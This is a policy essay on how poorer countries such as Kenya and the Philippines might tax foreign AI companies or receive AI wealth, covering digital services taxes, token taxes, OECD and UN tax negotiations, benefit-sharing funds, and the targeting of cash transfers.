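The last column matters for redistribution. When Britain introduced a 2 percent digital services tax in 2020, Google added 2 percent to the price of advertisements shown there. If an AI company does the same in Kenya, the translator pays $20.60 before VAT and the company is about as well off as before. Kenya still raises money, and can redistribute some of it if AI subscribers are richer than most people, but the money comes from its own residents instead of the company's shareholders.

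Companies taxed abroad may raise their prices there, according to ICTD, partly because their home country may tax the same income again. A company can often subtract tax it has paid abroad from its tax bill at home, but most countries that export services don't allow this for remote services unless a treaty requires it.

### What Kenya has collected

In 2021, Kenya introduced a 1.5 percent digital services tax on the revenue of foreign companies such as streaming platforms, ride-hailing apps and online marketplaces. The tax raised more each year, but it brought in only $5 million in 2024.

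In December 2024 the government replaced it with a "significant economic presence" tax. The new law sets a foreign digital company's taxable profit at 10 percent of its Kenyan revenue and taxes that at 30 percent, for an effective rate of 3 percent of revenue. Kenya can therefore call it a tax on profit without determining the company's actual profit.

In 2025, Parliament extended the tax from sales through a digital marketplace to everything foreigners sell over the internet, according to PwC. This matters for AI companies that sell subscriptions on their own websites. Parliament also dropped an exemption for companies with less than 5 million shillings (about $39,000) in yearly turnover, so a foreign company now owes the tax after a single sale, as Vellum's *The Evolving Digital Tax Landscape* points out. Dropping the exemption seems likely to produce a lot of paperwork for very little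 money. Under draft regulations, foreign companies would register through a simplified system or appoint a representative, then file and pay every month, according to EY's *Kenya Revenue Authority publishes draft regulations on Significant Economic Presence Tax* (2025).

Revenue from the tax doubled to 1.61 billion shillings in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Dawan Africa's *KRA hits KSh2.844 trillion in record tax collection*. This matches the $12 million that Human Rights Watch reports. The tax raised about 0.06 percent of everything the Kenya Revenue Authority collected, and the excise tax on betting raised ten times as much.

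At a rate of 3 percent, $12 million in tax implies that foreign companies declared about $400 million in Kenyan sales. If they made a 25 percent profit on those sales and Kenya could tax all of it at 30 percent, it would collect $30 million. Even if the physical presence rule no longer limited Kenya at all, it would therefore collect little from the sales that companies now declare. It could collect much more only if sales were much larger or if companies have been declaring only a small part of them.

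Nobody has published a good estimate of how much goes undeclared. Human Rights Watch thinks that governments acting alone struggle to enforce these taxes. But Kenya had collected 2.3 billion shillings from 454 foreign companies by the end of August 2025, mostly through the older tax, according to Mwanaspoti's *KRA nets Sh2.3bn from tech giants without local units*. This shows that hundreds of foreign companies will register and pay something. *When the rules break*, by the consultancy Africa Practice, suggests that supporters may see it as proof that an African state can tax companies with no local presence. If the total covers the whole period since the older tax began, as it appears to, the average company had paid about $39,000 over more than four years.

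Indonesia has raised far more through VAT. Its tax directorate reported collecting about 8.4 trillion rupiah, or roughly $530 million, on digital services in 2024, mostly from foreign sellers. Relative to the size of each country's economy, that is about four times what Kenya's levy raises. The difference in rates alone could explain most of the gap, since Indonesia charged 11 percent and Kenya's levy is 3 percent. Kenya also charges VAT on digital services, so comparing its levy with Indonesia's VAT doesn't show that Indonesia is better at collecting tax. The Philippine government expected its new VAT to raise a little over 100 billion pesos, or about $1.8 billion, in its first five years.

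### The token tax

Irwin and colleagues describe how a token tax could work. A token is a fragment of text, often a bit shorter than a word. If a customer uses $1 worth of tokens and the tax rate is 10 percent, the AI company would pay 10 cents to the government of the country where it bills that customer. Moving the servers to a tax haven would not change the tax owed. As in Korinek and Lockwood's version, businesses that buy AI to produce something else would be exempt, and so would AI companies with revenue below some threshold.

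The proposal relies on third-party reporting, which works well for wages. Here the third party is the cloud provider, the company whose computers run the model. Cloud providers already record how much computing each client uses, and Irwin and colleagues would have them track tokens as well and check the AI company's figures in up to three stages:

1. The cloud provider tries to verify the number of tokens from the outside, without seeing how the model works.
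2. If it can't, it charges a standard amount based on the average use of that type of model. Norway has taxed oil companies in a similar way. The standard amount would also vary by language, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to open its systems to an outside auditor.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two stages, so a government that wanted the tax today would have to start with the third. AI companies would resist because an auditor would see their trade secrets. They could also cheat by dividing the same text into tokens differently, secretly running a cheaper model than the one they sold, or having the model do much of its reasoning in tokens the auditor never sees.

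The cloud provider earns a lot of money from its AI clients, so it also has a reason to collude with them, much as a small employer has with a worker. Sometimes the cloud provider and the AI company are the same company. Irwin and colleagues would place the same duties on a combined company, which would then be checking itself. A tax office in Nairobi also has no more power over a data centre in Virginia than over the AI company that rents it.

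A bigger problem may be that most ordinary customers pay a flat monthly price, as the translator does, rather than paying by the token. The customers who do pay by the token are mostly businesses, which the proposal exempts. The government could instead charge 10 percent of the subscription price. It would then hardly need to count tokens, but the tax would amount to extra VAT on one product.

A state with a special tax on AI would also need to decide which products count as AI. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that "AI-ness" is hard to define. A separate chatbot subscription is easy to classify, but the price of an email service or a phone may include an AI assistant. Ordinary VAT avoids this question by taxing the whole price.

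Taxing AI where people use it also sends the money to the wrong country in some of the cases that matter most. The American retailer that replaced its Manila call centre would pay for its AI in the United States, so any token tax would go to the American government, and the exemption for businesses might reduce it to zero. Poor countries would collect only on what their own residents buy, which is unlikely to be much for now.

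### Objections to taxing AI use

A company can avoid a token tax by downloading an open model and running it on its own computers, where no cloud provider counts the tokens. Businesses that run models for their own work would be exempt anyway, so this loophole matters mainly for those that sell AI services to consumers. It would matter much more if governments dropped the exemption to tax automation itself. Irwin and colleagues suggest closing the loophole with an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. A state that can't keep its property registry up to date would depend on others to run such a system.

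Irwin and colleagues worry that AI companies will pass the tax on to users and price out those who can barely afford the service now. They recommend modelling this before anyone sets a rate. They also consider the objection that a tax would slow the spread of AI, which depends on falling prices. They propose delaying the tax until AI has clearly begun to transform growth. Waiting would cost a poor country little revenue at present, but the country might need several years to build a system to collect the tax.

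Africa Practice thinks that countries that import AI should worry less about discouraging investment than countries that produce it. The usual argument against taxing AI or computing power is that the tax penalises a country's own productive investment, but African countries mostly buy from companies whose investments are elsewhere. This is persuasive about the AI companies but less so about their customers, because a Kenyan accounting firm that pays more for AI becomes less competitive even if a foreign company built the model.

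A government could instead tax computing operations. It might find these easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues object that the tax would shrink whenever a company made its model more efficient. If a company halves the computing needed for the same answer, it pays half the tax, although the answer replaces just as much human work. A more basic problem for a poor country is that the computing takes place in data centres abroad.

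*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* concludes that a token tax is the least effective of the policies it considers for reducing inequality. Its model treats AI software and the physical capital that runs it, such as chips and robots, as separate but complementary inputs. Software is easy to copy and soon becomes plentiful, so its share of income eventually falls towards zero, and most income goes to the owners of the scarce hardware. A 10 percent tax on software raises 2 percent of national income when software earns 20 percent of that income, but only 0.1 percent when software's share falls to 1 percent.

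This result applies to the long run. In the short run, a token tax in the same model could reduce inequality more than a tax on capital in general, since even fewer people own AI than own other capital. The long-run result also depends on the tax falling only on the software. In practice, the price of a token also covers chips and electricity, so a tax set as a percentage of that price would still fall on the hardware's earnings after the software had become almost free. The model is therefore better evidence against a tax on software profits than against the tax that Irwin and colleagues describe.

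If foreigners own all the AI in a country, taxing it can't reduce inequality among residents by taking income from rich owners, because those owners live abroad. The tax can reduce inequality only through how the government spends the revenue.

### American retaliation and the stalled OECD deal

Irwin and colleagues also list the objection that the United States and China could use their economic power to block a token tax. Disputes over digital services taxes show how this might happen. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3 percent tax. Canada cancelled the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That August, he threatened countries that kept such taxes with tariffs and limits on exports of American chips. The chip limits would be a particular problem for a country trying to build its own AI industry. But Britain kept its 2 percent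 tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

India had one of the oldest taxes of this kind, a 6 percent "equalisation levy" that it charged from 2016 on payments to foreign companies for online advertising. Indian advertisers withheld the levy from these payments and sent it to the government. In 2020 India added a 2 percent levy on foreign companies' online sales. It kept both levies outside its income tax law so that tax treaties wouldn't apply to them. The American government concluded in 2021 that the 2 percent levy discriminated against American companies, and prepared tariffs in response. India then agreed to drop that levy once a global deal replaced it.

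Although the deal hadn't arrived, India abolished the 2 percent levy in August 2024, citing the burden on companies. The 6 percent levy ended on 1 April 2025, while India was seeking a trade agreement with the United States and one day before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. The second repeal looks very much like a concession. If India couldn't keep such a tax, Kenya has reason to worry about its own. Human Rights Watch reports that Kenya already faces strong American pressure.

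India still charges its version of VAT on foreign digital services, at 18 percent. American officials have complained about VAT as well, but a tax that local sellers also pay is harder to call discriminatory.

India was waiting for an OECD deal that more than 140 countries had committed to. One half of it, Pillar One, would have let countries tax a quarter of the largest companies' profits above 10 percent of revenue, divided according to where their customers are. It would have given Kenya less than 25 cents from the translator's subscription. Windfall Trust reports that the plan has stalled, mainly because of American objections. Even if governments revived it, a country that provided 0.1 percent of a company's revenue could tax only 0.1 percent of that quarter. For a company with yearly profits of $40 billion on revenue of $100 billion, that would be $7.5 million of profit, or $2.25 million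 in tax at Kenya's 30 percent rate.

The other half, Pillar Two, sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. It is going ahead, but in early 2026 governments agreed to exempt American companies from much of it. Kenya is moving to enforce its own 15 percent minimum tax, according to Tongola, in *KRA moves to enforce 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies*. A tax of this type tops up the tax on profits that a company books in the country, so it raises nothing from an AI company that books no profits there.

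### The UN tax convention

Many African governments saw the OECD as a club of rich countries and wanted the United Nations to write the rules. At their initiative, the UN General Assembly started a process in December 2022 that led to negotiations on a tax convention and two attached agreements, called protocols, one of which covers services sold across borders. The sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and continues until 10 December. EY expects three more rounds in 2027, with the final texts going to the General Assembly that September (*UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*, 2026).

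The United States walked out of the talks on the planned convention in February 2025, at the first session on how to organise them. Its delegate called the convention an overreach that conflicted with American priorities, and invited other countries to leave too. No other major economy did, but the country with the most important AI companies is absent from the talks.

Under the draft protocol from July 2026, the customer's country could tax payments for "automated digital services", even if the seller had no physical presence there. The definition covers services that a company provides online with minimal human involvement, such as cloud computing and search engines. EY doesn't list AI subscriptions among the examples, but they seem to fit. The government could tax the whole payment at a rate up to a maximum that the draft leaves blank. A company could instead choose to pay tax on a share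 of its profit.

African countries have proposed letting governments tax companies where customers pay and where the company engages with the market, which could include subscriptions and social media advertising. Neither their draft of the protocol nor the Europeans' was adopted as the basis for the talks, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026). *Submission Related to Workstream 1* (Latif, 2026), by a tax scholar at the University of Nairobi, proposes that the payer withhold the tax, with a cap of 5 percent for automated digital services. At that rate, the tax on the translator's subscription would be $1, compared with the 60 cents that Kenya charges now.

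Many OECD countries reject taxes on the whole payment. One reason is that a 5 percent tax on revenue takes all the profit of a company with a 5 percent margin. The draft's alternative lets the customer's country tax "a reasonable allocation" of the company's profits, but it doesn't define what is reasonable. Almost nobody is satisfied with it. Switzerland and France called it unpredictable and unworkable, and Kenya thought it prone to abuse. ICTD found a loophole that might let a company place a few employees in a country and then owe tax there only on the income those employees produce. A large group could also leave very little profit in the subsidiary that makes the sales.

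IISD reports that delegates seem to agree on covering digital services taxes and to broadly support preventing several countries from taxing the same sale. If they can't reach consensus on the rest, they can decide by majority vote, which favours developing countries because there are more of them. European governments have responded by asking for the right to choose which provisions apply to which of their existing treaties. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) describes the August round as an important procedural gain for African negotiators but not a breakthrough on substance.

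Much of the money at stake falls under existing tax treaties, which cover more than 80 percent of the world's trade in services. The July draft didn't settle whether the protocol would override them. A revised draft of the main convention appeared on 16 November, but the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi* says it still leaves several of the most important questions open. At the end of the first week in Nairobi, Ireland, speaking for the European Union, insisted that countries should have to change existing commitments only if they explicitly agree. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention*, a campaign group's running account of the talks, estimates that taxing multinationals where they do business would raise an extra $500 billion a year worldwide. The estimate covers every industry and assumes that governments apply the principle in full, which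 the EU's position would make unlikely.

The protocol would apply only to companies resident in the countries that sign it. If an American AI company sold to the translator directly from the United States, Kenya could still tax the sale and would still risk American retaliation. The Philippines would still be bound by its treaty with the United States. The protocol would make a difference if the company sold through a subsidiary in, for example, Ireland, and Ireland had signed.

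Even then, Kenya might not gain revenue. The maximum rate would apply to Kenya's 3 percent levy, so if negotiators settled on 2 percent, Kenya would have to cut its share of each $20 subscription from 60 cents to 40. In return, Ireland would let the company subtract those 40 cents from its Irish tax, so the company would have less reason to add them to the translator's bill. The draft excludes VAT, so Kenya could keep collecting its $3.20.

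## Proposals to send AI wealth across borders

A poor country that can't tax a foreign AI company might still get some of the company's money if the company, its owners or its home government chose to send it. Researchers call this international benefit sharing. The country would have no tax claim to enforce, so the most important difference between the proposals is what would make anyone pay.

### Profits, shares, levies, gifts and access

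Suppose an American AI company is worth $1 trillion and earns $30 billion a year. It could promise to give away part of its profits once they pass a very high level, or put some of its shares into a fund that pays people abroad. Congress could tax the company and pass part of the revenue to an international body. The founders could give away their own money. Or the company could let people in poorer countries use its models cheaply instead of sending money.

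While a company is growing, a promise to share its profits is worth much less than a fund that holds its shares. In January, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and most other companies that only build AI models as hugely unprofitable, although investors already valued the largest at hundreds of billions of dollars. A share of their profits would have paid nothing, but a fund that held their stock could have sold some. Shares are also harder to hide than profits, though their price can collapse.

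Governments have occasionally taxed their own residents for the benefit of foreigners. France has charged a levy on airline tickets since 2006 and passes part of the revenue to Unitaid, an international agency that helps poorer countries get medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Only a few other countries have done the same. A levy on AI profits could work the same way, but most of those profits are in the United States and China, so one of those two governments would have to charge it.

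Companies most readily offer to share AI wealth by giving people access to AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, long supported a universal basic income but now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give people the use of AI instead of cash, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). When OpenAI invited outsiders to develop its policy ideas, it offered grants of up to $100,000 in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its own models. A company can value such credits at list price, though serving the extra user may cost it far less.

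A farmer can't buy food with AI credits unless she can sell them, and giving her cash would be simpler. Free access may not be enough even for people who want to use AI. Klinova lists poor support for many languages and weak performance in local conditions among the obstacles. Klinova also points out that an AI system able to discover drugs might still not be used on diseases of the poor, because treating those diseases brings little profit.

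Clare, Manning and Dennis suggest in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that sharing access to AI may be redundant, because open models have already been downloaded hundreds of millions of times in more than 150 countries and prices are falling without any sharing programme. They think sharing money gives recipients the most freedom but is hard to arrange.

### The Windfall Clause and the global dividend

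The best-known plan for sharing profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, published in 2020. An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. The share would rise in brackets, like an income tax, with each bracket defined by the company's profits as a percentage of world output.

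Yelizarova gives 1 percent of world output as an example of a threshold. That is now about $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year. If the clause took 20 percent of profits above that threshold, a company with profits of $1.5 trillion would owe $60 billion.

The proposal depends on companies signing early. For a company that sees a 1 percent chance of ever owing $60 billion a year, the expected cost is $600 million a year, and less after discounting for the delay. In return, it gets goodwill from governments and its own staff. Once the profits arrive, signing would cost the full $60 billion a year, and no company would volunteer. A company that had already signed would then have a $60 billion a year incentive to look for a way out of the contract.

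A company that wanted to avoid paying would probably find a way. Yelizarova points out that companies can shift, hide or reinvest profits, and can put off reaching a threshold indefinitely. A company on course to earn $1.3 trillion could spend an extra $100 billion on research and owe nothing. The clause could also fail even if no company tried to avoid it. Twenty companies earning $200 billion each would together make $4 trillion, more than 3 percent of world output, but none would come near the threshold.

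O'Keefe and colleagues did not specify who would receive the money, saying only that it should benefit humanity broadly. Even if a company signed a clause, then, a country such as Malawi could not claim any particular sum. No leading AI company is known to have signed one.

Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the Windfall Trust, proposes a global dividend that would reach people more directly. A worldwide fund would make regular payments, starting with the poorest communities and expanding to others as money came in. Every person would have a legal claim on the fund, so the payments would be more like a shareholder's dividends than charity.

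She suggests several ways to fill the fund. It could own shares in AI companies, though someone would have to buy them before they became too expensive, and the profits might go instead to chipmakers or to firms that quietly automate their offices. AI providers could require large customers to pay into the fund when they replace much of their workforce. A provider that enforced this rule would lose customers to rivals that didn't, so nearly all providers would have to adopt it. Governments could also tax income from AI and put part of the revenue into the fund.

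No government or company has agreed to any of these proposals. Yelizarova responds that crises create institutions, and cites the 44 countries that met at Bretton Woods in 1944 and founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Bretton Woods is a fair example of how quickly governments can act after a catastrophe. But both institutions mostly lend money and pay no one a dividend, and the countries that contribute the most have the most votes.

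Other calls for an international fund are vaguer or smaller. Clare and colleagues mention a multilateral fund and an "AI Growth Bond", either of which would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for $3 billion for a global AI fund that would pay for skills, data and computing power in developing countries rather than distribute dividends. If $3 billion is what the United Nations thinks it can raise, a fund large enough to pay dividends is far from feasible.

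### Anthropic's fund and the founders' pledges

The AI company Anthropic made a more definite offer in *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026. The company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approved. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by 50 percent above a set baseline.

Suppose the baseline were $1 trillion. The fund would start with shares worth $50 billion. If the company's value rose to $1.5 trillion and the board added the extra 2 percent, the fund would hold 7 percent, or $105 billion, more than double its starting value. This neatly avoids the threshold problem in the Windfall Clause, because the fund holds shares from the first day and its stake can grow as the company succeeds, though the board decides whether to increase it.

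Anthropic says the fund could make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", and that it might, for example, help workers affected by AI. Both a laid-off call-centre agent in Manila and a laid-off accountant in Ohio would fit that description. A week after the announcement, the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026).

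The fund would also be a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this structure over a conventional charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving. That flexibility also means nobody outside the company would have a right to the money. A later board could spend it all on American job training, and a Filipino worker would have no grounds to object.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation is already a larger fund of this type. It held about 26 percent of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. Its first big commitment was $25 billion for health research and protection against AI risks, with no cash payments to the public.

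Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and its staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, NDTV reports. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defends philanthropy partly by citing its record in poor countries, where he credits the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's HIV programme, with helping to save tens of millions of lives. That makes it plausible that some of the money will go abroad, but it also suggests the money would go to health programmes. That might be the right choice, since health programmes have a better record of saving lives than cash transfers do, but it would do little to replace lost wages.

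### National plans

The plans with the most political support in 2026 would share AI wealth within one country. *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, by Gardels, quotes OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. OpenAI doesn't specify where the fund would get its money. Altman has separately suggested taxing companies above a certain size 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. OpenAI also proposes an international network of institutes, but its purpose would be to test AI systems and share safety information, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*.

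US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a more drastic bill in June. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, which would give the federal government half of each leading company, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would be worth about $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 percent would give everyone in the United States about $1,000, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). Foreign shareholders would lose half of their stakes, and foreigners would get none of the payments.

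In January, Amodei called for progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies. In June, he suggested in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a basic income. He was writing mainly about American policy. The essay discusses developing countries separately, as part of a proposal for a coalition of democracies that would share chips and coordinate their rules. Amodei hopes the coalition could bring developing countries the benefits of AI, for example through joint approval of new medicines, but he doesn't propose sending them cash. Members would also have to meet the coalition's standards, which would exclude many of the poorest countries, at least at first.

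| Proposal | Who would pay | What triggers payment | Who could receive it | What is binding so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign | Profits above a set share of world output | Humanity broadly, with no named recipients | Nothing, as no leading company is known to have signed |
| Global dividend | AI companies, their customers or governments | Not settled | Individuals everywhere, the poorest first | Nothing |
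| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's shareholders | Stockholder approval, then growth in the company's value | Undecided, and could include people abroad | The company's own commitment, if stockholders approve |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Not settled | A new law | Citizens | Nothing |
| Sanders's bill | Shareholders of large AI companies | Passage of the bill | People in the United States | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
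| Amodei's tax proposals | AI companies or people with capital gains | A new law, after lasting job losses | Americans who need income support | Nothing |

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the companion to Amodei's essay, is also written for the United States, but it describes the underlying principles as "intended to be global". Its framework sets out different responses for unemployment of roughly 5 percent, 10 percent and more. These thresholds would be hard to apply in a country without unemployment benefits, because few people there can afford to be unemployed. A call-centre agent who loses her job and starts selling phone credit on the street still counts as employed, so the official unemployment rate might hardly change even if incomes fell by half.

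National plans would also leave less for everyone else. If Sanders's bill passed, each existing Anthropic share would represent half as much of the company, including any shares Anthropic had set aside for its fund. Similar ideas are spreading to other rich countries. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), by a British member of parliament, calls for a "National AI Dividend Fund" for Britain.

### Would anyone pay foreigners?

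The moral case for sharing AI wealth across borders is that AI companies trained their models on text, images and code from all over the world. Sanders argues that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, the wealth it generates "must benefit humanity", according to Thomson Reuters. That is a good argument for a global dividend, but his fund would pay only Americans. If the $350 billion a year he hopes to pay out were shared among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year.

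The argument from common inheritance is weaker on how much each person should get. If people's claims were proportional to their contributions, most of the money would go to speakers of English and a few other languages with a lot of text online, and a farmer who has never written anything on the internet might get nothing. Yelizarova avoids this by giving everyone an equal claim as a human being. But then the training data adds little to the argument, because vaccines and semiconductors also rest on centuries of shared knowledge, and nobody pays a global dividend on those.

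She also suggests a bargain in which AI companies get broad exemptions from copyright law and society gets a living income in return. But each parliament can grant exemptions only in its own country. If the US Congress struck such a deal, it would presumably ask for payments to Americans.

International law has one clear case of common inheritance. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and requires countries to share the financial benefits of mining them, with particular attention to developing countries. More than forty years later, the authority that administers this rule has distributed no mining revenue. The United States never ratified the treaty, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters. AI looks harder to share than the seabed because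 companies already own it.

Self-interest may be a more reliable motive than justice. Clare and colleagues list reasons why a leading AI country might share benefits, such as competing with China for influence or persuading other countries to adopt safety standards. Amodei adds that an employment crisis in one country can spread to others. Similar reasons helped sustain foreign aid throughout the Cold War. But self-interest also determines where the money goes. A government that wants allies will pay Kenya or the Philippines before it pays Burundi. It will also attach conditions, and it may stop paying when its interests change.

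Amodei warns billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". The political pressure he describes comes from people who can vote in American elections, which people in Dhaka can't do. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. If so, they have good reason to pay the public in the country that regulates them and much less reason to pay anyone else.

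Foreign aid is the best available test of whether governments will keep sending money to people who can't vote for them, and it shows that they will send some. Since 2003, under presidents of both parties, the United States has spent more than $100 billion on PEPFAR, its program to fight HIV/AIDS abroad. In 2002, a forecast of that much spending would have seemed far too optimistic.

But aid also shows that promises do little to bind governments. In 1970 rich countries accepted a target of 0.7 percent of national income. In 2024 the main donors gave an average of 0.33 percent, about $212 billion in total, and only four of them met the target. Their aid fell by about 7 percent that year after adjusting for inflation. It fell further in 2025, as the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and Britain announced it would cut its aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay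 for defence.

These governments made the cuts because they had other priorities, not because they could no longer afford to pay, so AI growth alone may not reverse them. Fortune reported in June that President Trump, whose administration closed USAID, has also talked about AI companies "giving back something to the public", by which he meant the American public.

### Paying people without going through the state

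Money from abroad would not have to pass through the recipients' government. GiveDirectly, an American charity, has given more than $800 million to over 1.5 million people since 2009, mostly in Africa. Its staff go from house to house in a village to register people. The charity then sends money to each person's mobile-money account, and the recipient withdraws it from a local agent, often a shopkeeper. Other staff phone recipients afterwards to check that the money arrived.

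Cash transfers seem to help when a lot of money arrives at once. In part of western Kenya, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of some 10,500 poor households. At their peak, the transfers equaled about 15 percent of the local economy. Egger and colleagues compared villages randomly assigned to receive more or less cash. They estimated in 2022 that each dollar given raised local output by about $2.50, and that prices rose by only about 0.1 percent.

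GiveDirectly's known large fraud occurred in 2022 in South Kivu, a remote and insecure province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some of its own staff conspired with others to steal about $900,000 meant for more than 1,700 families. The charity normally has mobile-money agents register recipients' SIM cards, but because the area had few agents, it had let its staff do this, which allowed them to take control of the accounts. The families lost most or all of their money, though the total stolen was less than 1 percent of what GiveDirectly paid out worldwide that year.

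A charity like this avoids the treasury and the tax office, but it depends on the state for much else. The government has to let it operate. In most countries a person needs an identity document to register a SIM card or open a mobile-money account, and a central bank supervises the companies that hold the money. Police and courts deal with thieves. During the pandemic, GiveDirectly paid people in Togo through the government's platform, which identified them by their voter cards.

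Scale is another difficulty. If Anthropic's fund held $50 billion and spent 4 percent of it a year, it would give away $2 billion annually. In about five months, it would spend as much as GiveDirectly has delivered in more than fifteen years. A charity could hire more staff, but it would have to supervise them, and GiveDirectly took months to discover the theft in South Kivu.

Direct payment therefore works better for bypassing a greedy or badly run treasury than for bypassing an absent state. Kenya taxes incomes poorly, but it has identity cards, a well-regulated mobile-money system and agents in most villages, so a charity can pay people there at low cost. In eastern Congo, where bypassing the state would be most useful, GiveDirectly had to use its own employees to replace one missing part of that system, and that was where it lost the money.

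## Paying everyone or only the poor when incomes are unseen

A government that gets money from AI, whether through a tax or from a foreign fund, has to decide whether to pay everyone the same amount, as a universal basic income does, or try to pay only the poor. Equal payments don't require the government to know anyone's income. But Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, argue that a government that can't see incomes may still do more good by trying to pick out the poor, even if it misses more than half of them.

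### A basic income when few people pay income tax

Hanna and Olken treat a basic income as the starting point of a tax schedule. If a person who earns y has α(y) left after taxes and payments, the basic income is α(0), the amount that someone with no earnings has. Everyone receives it, but the government has to raise the money, so some people pay more in extra tax than they get.

Suppose a country pays each of its ten adults $100, which costs $1,000. If it can tax all ten in proportion to their incomes, a person with an average income pays $100 and breaks even. Someone who earns half the average gains $50, and someone who earns twice the average loses $100. If only two of the ten earn enough to owe income tax, those two pay $500 each. The other eight keep the full $100, whether they are destitute or fairly comfortable.

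In many poorer countries, only about two in ten workers pay income tax. Hanna and Olken cite Jensen's finding that 87.5 percent of workers in Indonesia and 79 percent in Peru earn too little to owe it. If income tax paid for a basic income there, a family near the bottom of the income distribution would gain as much as one at the 70th percentile, and the few taxpayers would face steep increases. VAT could take back some of the payment from comfortable families, but only roughly in proportion to what they spend.

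### Predicting who is poor

To pay only the poor, the government needs some other evidence of how people live. Cash programmes reached 1.36 billion people in 2020, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), and many of them choose recipients with a proxy-means test, which works like this:

1. Statisticians survey a sample of households about how much they consume and about traits that an official can check, such as the roof, the number of rooms and whether there is a motorbike.
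2. They run a regression, which finds the weights on these traits that best predict consumption.
3. Officials go from door to door recording the same traits for millions of households, and a computer turns each household's traits into a score, which is its predicted consumption.
4. The government pays every household whose score is below a cutoff.

A hypothetical formula predicts a household's monthly consumption per person. It starts at $80, subtracts $6 for each member of the household, and adds $10 for a tiled roof, $15 for a refrigerator and $20 for a motorbike. A family of five with a tiled roof and a motorbike scores 80 − 30 + 10 + 20 = $80. The cutoff is $70, so the family gets nothing. But the father needs the motorbike for his work as a delivery rider, and the family actually consumes only $55 per person. A retired couple with none of these possessions scores 80 − 12 = $68 and qualifies,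 although their son abroad sends them enough to spend $120 each.

Leaving out the family adds to the programme's exclusion error, the share of people it is meant for who don't get paid. Paying the couple adds to its inclusion error, the share of people it is not meant for who do get paid. If the government raised the cutoff to $85, it would pay the family but also more households like the couple. If the cutoff is so high that everyone qualifies, the programme becomes a basic income, which leaves nobody out but pays every rich household.

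Real formulas are longer, but they produce the same kinds of errors. Hanna and Olken tested the formulas used in Indonesia and Peru on surveys from 2010 and 2011 that recorded both traits and actual consumption. The surveys covered 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They used half of each sample to estimate the weights, on 82 variables in Indonesia and 72 in Peru, and the other half to check the predictions. The traits explained 53 to 66 percent of the variation in consumption.

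The simulated programmes targeted roughly the poorest third of households in Indonesia and the poorest 28 percent in Peru. To reach 80 percent of these households, the government would also have had to pay between 22 and 31 percent of the other households.

### How a list that misses most of the poor can win

Hanna and Olken then fixed the budget and looked for the cutoff that did the most good. For Indonesia they used $1.83 billion a year, about the size of a real cash programme there. With some 60 million households in the country, an equal payment would come to about $30 per household. They measured the good done with a standard formula,

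U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ),

where yᵢ is household i's income per person, bᵢ is the payment it gets, and ρ sets how much more a dollar matters to the poor than to the rich. They used ρ = 3, so an extra dollar does eight times as much good in a household with half the income.

The best Indonesian programme by this measure paid only 19 percent of the population. It missed 58.2 percent of the people it was meant for (its exclusion error) and had an inclusion error of 7.4 percent. The best Peruvian programme paid 18 percent and missed 52.4 percent. In *Targeting poverty* (2018), an interview by the American Economic Association, Olken said, "You're actually excluding more of the people in need".

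Out of every 100 Indonesian households, 33 belong to the target group. If the money were split equally among all 100, each would get $30 and the target group would get only a third. The best programme pays about $160 each to 14 households in the target group and 5 outside it, so almost three quarters of the money goes to the target group.

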